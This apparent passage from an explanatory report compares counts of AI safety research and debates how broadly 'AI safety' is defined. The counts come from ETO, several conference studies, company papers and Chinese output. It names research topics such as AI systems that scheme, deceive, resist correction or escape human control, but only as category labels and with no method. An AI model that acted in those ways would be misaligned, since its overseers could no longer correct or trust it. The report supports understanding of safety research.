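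Microsoft, with 326 articles, ranks second to Google among companies, followed by IBM with 241, Amazon with 194 and the Chinese company Tencent with 162. Baidu is tenth with 76. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI model developers, are not in the top ten. Semafor had already noted in 2024 that OpenAI was not among the leading contributors.

A company may rank low only because it publishes little. The corpus can miss private work and research that a company posts only on its own website. Since several of the largest AI developers are American, the count may also understate the American share of safety research, although Chinese companies and military researchers have unpublished work too.

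Safety research makes up a fairly large share of the AI articles that companies publish: about 8% at Google, 7% at Microsoft and 9% at IBM, compared with about 3% for the field as a whole. Alibaba's share, 3.4%, is the lowest of the nine companies that appear in both of ETO's top-ten lists. Companies may do proportionally more safety research than universities, or they may be more willing to publish safety research than work that would help their competitors build better products.

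## Disagreement over what counts, and what other counts find

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counts several kinds of research that have little to do with one another as AI safety. Its 2024 post highlighted especially prominent, fast-growing clusters of safety papers, which dealt with data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and out-of-distribution detection (getting a model to notice when an input is unlike its training data). None of these themes is specific to extreme risks, such as an AI system that escapes human control or helps someone make a biological weapon. The post doesn't break down the 30,000 articles by subject, so it doesn't show how many dealt with such risks.

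A smaller review gives some idea of what a broad category of AI safety research contains. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for AI papers with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align". They read the candidates and kept 383. Of eight types of risk, these papers most often addressed noise and outliers, such as wrong labels in training data, and least often addressed undesirable behaviour, which includes systems that resist correction.

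### Narrow and broad views of safety

Some people would reserve the word "safety" for catastrophic risk. A month before ETO's post, *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for more than a decade, wants one name for keeping AI from killing everyone and another for making banks' AI lend fairly. He argues that different problems call for different thinking. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, also prefers that people name the exact concern, such as deepfakes.

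On this view, a broad count can double without any new papers on catastrophic risk. There is evidence that such papers are rare, which readers could not tell from ETO's figures. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 28 of them, or 0.04%, were mainly about controlling untrusted AI, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk.

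Still, 28 is too low as a count of all the research that might prevent a catastrophe. Each paper got only one main topic, and the sample included 761 papers on interpretability and 398 on training models to be aligned, some of which may help prevent one. Silva also left out workshops and preprints, where much of this work appears.

The number of papers that count under the narrow view depends partly on whether work on today's systems will help with more powerful ones. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a post written for the effective altruism community, argues that at least some of it probably will. A commenter on the post replied that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that research with other aims will rarely help with the core problems. If the commenter is right, most of the research in ETO's category is irrelevant for people worried about extinction.

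Others think safety should cover all harms from AI. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that the term had always been broad and that the UK's AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow it in 2023. Albergotti gives the opposite history, in which a small group worried about catastrophe used the term for most of the preceding decade and people who studied bias thought of themselves as working in a separate field.

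In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) avoid the argument over history by asking which concept of AI safety would be best to have. They propose that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. They think many safety researchers treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal, even though these researchers would accept this definition if asked. They argue that the boundary matters because it affects who collaborates, who gets funding and whom policymakers consult. They would rather people judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits.

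Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh have more practical reasons for a broad definition. They argue that equating safety with existential risk could exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt those risks against safety measures in general. They also see AI safety as continuous with older engineering work on safe aircraft and medicines. Harding and Kirk-Giannini disagree on this last point, arguing against treating the field as a branch of safety engineering.

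Several papers in Silva's sample support the case for a broad definition. They found that filters and training methods meant to stop toxic language harm some of the people who use the systems, especially speakers of African American English. A safety measure causes this harm, but the researchers presented their findings as ethics. The papers also count as ethics under Silva's narrow definition, but they would probably count as safety under ETO's because they concern unwanted bias.

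Safety and ethics researchers mostly work separately, though they share some concerns. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that 83% of collaborations in their network of authors stayed within either safety or ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 ethics papers and found that both groups worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. The nearly even split reflects how they collected the papers, so it doesn't measure the relative size of the fields.

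### Where this leaves ETO's definition

People who take the broad view could object that ETO leaves out most policy research, arguments about what fairness should mean, and studies of indirect harm. Silva's data suggest that such exclusions matter. Of the 4,226 ethics papers in that sample, 949 were about privacy, 313 about normative and philosophical questions, and 183 about governance and law. Together these made up a third of the ethics papers and about 2% of the whole sample. ETO ordinarily excludes most work of these kinds.

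However, ETO's category includes some research that Harding and Kirk-Giannini's excludes. It covers research on AI systems that coordinate well with people, even if the aim is to make the system more useful and nobody is at risk of harm.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) deliberately chose a broad definition, which is a fairly good reply to people with the narrow view. If a broad category makes up only 2% or 3% of AI research, the part that deals with catastrophic risk must be even smaller. It is a weaker reply to people who want policy and normative work included, because the definition still leaves that work out. Subtotals by theme would help both groups. ETO took a step in that direction in its 2026 update by giving adversarial machine learning its own page.

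This dispute is about the term "AI safety" in general, and much of it predates ETO's post. Criticism of the post itself seems scarce. The main example is an April 2024 article in which Semafor questioned whether 2% is a small number more than it questioned ETO's method. Researchers at Georgetown already knew the term was hard to define. Toner and Acharya had called AI safety a "fuzzy catch-all" in 2022.

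### Other counts

Several counts besides Silva's and Roytburg and Miller's also use other samples. A second 2026 conference count covers three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers generative AI papers from large companies and universities. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, covers papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) covers papers with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors.

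| Count | Sample | What counts as safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva | 69,290 papers, ten conferences, 2020–25 | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | 3.1% overall; 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 |
| Second 2026 conference count | 55,794 papers, three conferences, 2019–26 | Much the same; fairness and explainability kept apart | 4.2% overall; 0.3% in 2019, 1.0% in 2022, 8.3% in 2026 |
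| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 papers, twelve conferences, 2020–25 | Also robustness and explainability, but not fairness | 2.8%, plus 0.6% that mixed safety and ethics |
| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 generative AI papers, five companies and six universities, January 2020 to March 2025 | Reducing harm or improving reliability, before or after release | 12.5% |
| Delaney and colleagues | Papers from three companies, January 2022 to July 2024 | Technical work against large-scale accidents and misuse | 80 papers; no share |
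| Concordia AI | Chinese papers on frontier models, April 2023 to May 2024 | Alignment, robustness, monitoring and wider risks | Nearly 15 a month, up from 6; no share |

The two 2026 conference counts are not independent checks on each other. Both used DeepSeek language models, sorted papers into almost the same four classes, and covered three of the same conferences.

### How much the definition matters

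The cleanest test of the definition compares two classifications of the same papers, which rules out venue and year as explanations for any difference. Silva matched 4,317 papers that Roytburg and Miller had also classified. Of the 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller called safety, Silva's model put only 27% in that class. It put 31% in reliability and explainability, 32% in general machine learning and 10% in ethics. Some of the difference may be error, since each team used a different model, but the two agreed on 81% of the ethics papers.

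Yet both teams found that safety made up about 3% of their samples, even though they mostly counted different papers. Silva's first pass labelled 3,172 papers as safety, but judging by the figures for the matched set, only about 680 of those were among the papers that both teams classified. Roytburg and Miller kept only papers that matched at least one of their 216 keywords, and they didn't have the 2025 papers from NeurIPS or ICML. Similar percentages are therefore weak evidence that two counts measured the same thing.

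The trustworthy-AI count came even closer to the Almanac's safety total, though by coincidence. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* describes work by Autumn Toney and Emelia Probasco of CSET, who searched AI articles for terms from a US government framework for managing AI risk. They found 18 clusters on the Map of Science in which at least a quarter of the articles matched. Those clusters held 29,858 articles from the last five years of data, and the Almanac's total at the time was about 30,000. ETO called the comparison very rough.

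The match means little, because the two methods err in different directions. The 29,858 figure includes every article in a cluster, even though up to three-quarters of them may contain none of the search terms. Some clusters cover differential privacy and federated learning, which protect personal data and mostly fall outside ETO's definition of safety. But CSET found the terms "safety", "reliability" and "robustness" scattered widely across AI clusters, so the 18 clusters must miss many relevant papers.

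The definition used also greatly affects counts of company and Chinese research. Strauss and colleagues found 383 safety and reliability papers from companies, nearly five times as many as Delaney and colleagues. The Strauss count included research on harms after release, covered two more companies and a longer period, and accepted any paper with at least one company author. Delaney and colleagues required the first author to work at the company, unless the paper was on the company's website.

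Concordia AI's count of 15 papers a month is roughly a tenth of the rate that ETO's current data suggest for China in 2023 and 2024, assuming constant growth. Concordia AI left out safety research on smaller models, which ETO's count can include. The monthly figure is also old, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter announced a new edition of the report in 2026.

### How much years and venues matter

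Safety research, narrowly defined, has grown so fast that including one more year can change the result. More than half of Silva's 2,182 safety papers came out in 2025, and leaving out that year would lower safety's share of the sample from 3.1% to 1.8%. ETO's 2% came from articles published up to 2022. In that year, safety's share was only 1.0% in the second 2026 conference count.

Broad categories have grown more slowly than narrow ones. Silva found that safety's share of papers rose about thirteenfold from 2020 to 2025, while ethics stayed between 5% and 7%. ETO's safety share only about doubled from 2017 to 2022. In the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), Stanford HAI counted 992 "responsible AI" papers at leading conferences in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, a rise of 29%. Silva's count of safety papers rose from 160 to 580 over the same period. A broad count therefore hides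 both how few papers deal with advanced AI and how quickly their number is rising.

The counts also cover different venues. ETO's corpus includes articles from ordinary journals in medicine, engineering and other fields, whereas the conference counts cover the most selective part of AI research. Adding Silva's fairness papers to the safety papers and excluding 2025 gives a combined share of a little over 4%, compared with about 3% in ETO's data for 2019 to 2024. This assumes that fairness made up the same part of ethics research every year. Three of Silva's ten conferences specialise in ethics, which raises the 4% figure, but that figure also omits robustness and explainability papers that ETO would count. Leading conferences probably publish proportionally more safety research than the AI field as a whole.

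Strauss and colleagues found a share of 12.5% in an even narrower sample, which included only generative AI papers from eleven prominent institutions and so had no farming or radiology journals to lower the share. They also found that OpenAlex, which ETO uses too, had no papers from Anthropic, so they collected those from the company's website.

### Whether 2% is small

Safety is a small share of AI research, but it is larger than some other topics. The Almanac includes 55,000 or more safety articles from 2019 to 2024, over twice the roughly 23,000 on autonomy, which covers self-driving technology and multi-agent systems. Safety has far fewer articles than large language models, with 130,000, or AI in medicine, with nearly 200,000.

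Effective accelerationists, who think that people overstate the risks of AI, argue that 30,000 papers is a lot for such a young technology. In Semafor's April 2024 article, Albergotti asked how many papers on car safety anyone had written before the Model T went on sale. The analogy is weak, because banks, hospitals and social media companies were already using machine learning by 2017. The underlying point is fair, though, since a field can be 2% of a very large total and still have enough people working on it.

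Few of the people who wrote the articles in ETO's current count are full-time safety specialists. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts technical staff at AI safety organisations at the equivalent of 620 full-time workers. That many people would have had to write about 15 articles each per year to produce them all, so most of the articles must come from researchers elsewhere. This is good news only if their work is relevant to the risks in question.

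The history of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, gives some support to the technology companies' argument that safety is part of their ordinary work. Researchers first developed RLHF as a safety technique, and it also made chatbots more useful. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, the number of arXiv papers on it grew from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as it became standard practice and stopped being a safety topic. The 2025 figure is higher than the total number of safety papers Silva found for that year, though the samples differ. Whether to count such papers again depends on the definition of safety research. Delaney and colleagues, who put 39% of their 80 papers under improving human feedback, acknowledge that there is no clear line between safety research and work that makes models more capable.

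Delaney and colleagues mention several reasons companies might not publish their safety work: competitors could use it, attackers could learn how to get around safeguards, and writing a paper takes time. In Strauss and colleagues' data, safety and reliability made up a larger share of the companies' published generative AI papers (about 15%) than of the universities' (12%). But only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial use.

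Bengio and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion in *Science*, treating a share of 1–3% as a sign of neglect. The share is consistent with neglect but doesn't prove it, because neglect means getting less attention than a problem needs, and a count of papers doesn't measure need. The other 97% or so is also not all aimed at making AI more powerful, since about a tenth of AI research consists of medical applications.

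Delaney and colleagues counted the companies' papers on each safety problem and found none on multi-agent safety, one on model organisms (models that researchers deliberately build to misbehave in order to study them) and two on systems that are safe by design. They also considered whether the companies had commercial, regulatory or reputational reasons to do more in each area, and expected little increase in any of the three. These findings are better evidence that those companies were neglecting those problems in mid-2024 than a low share of all AI papers would be.
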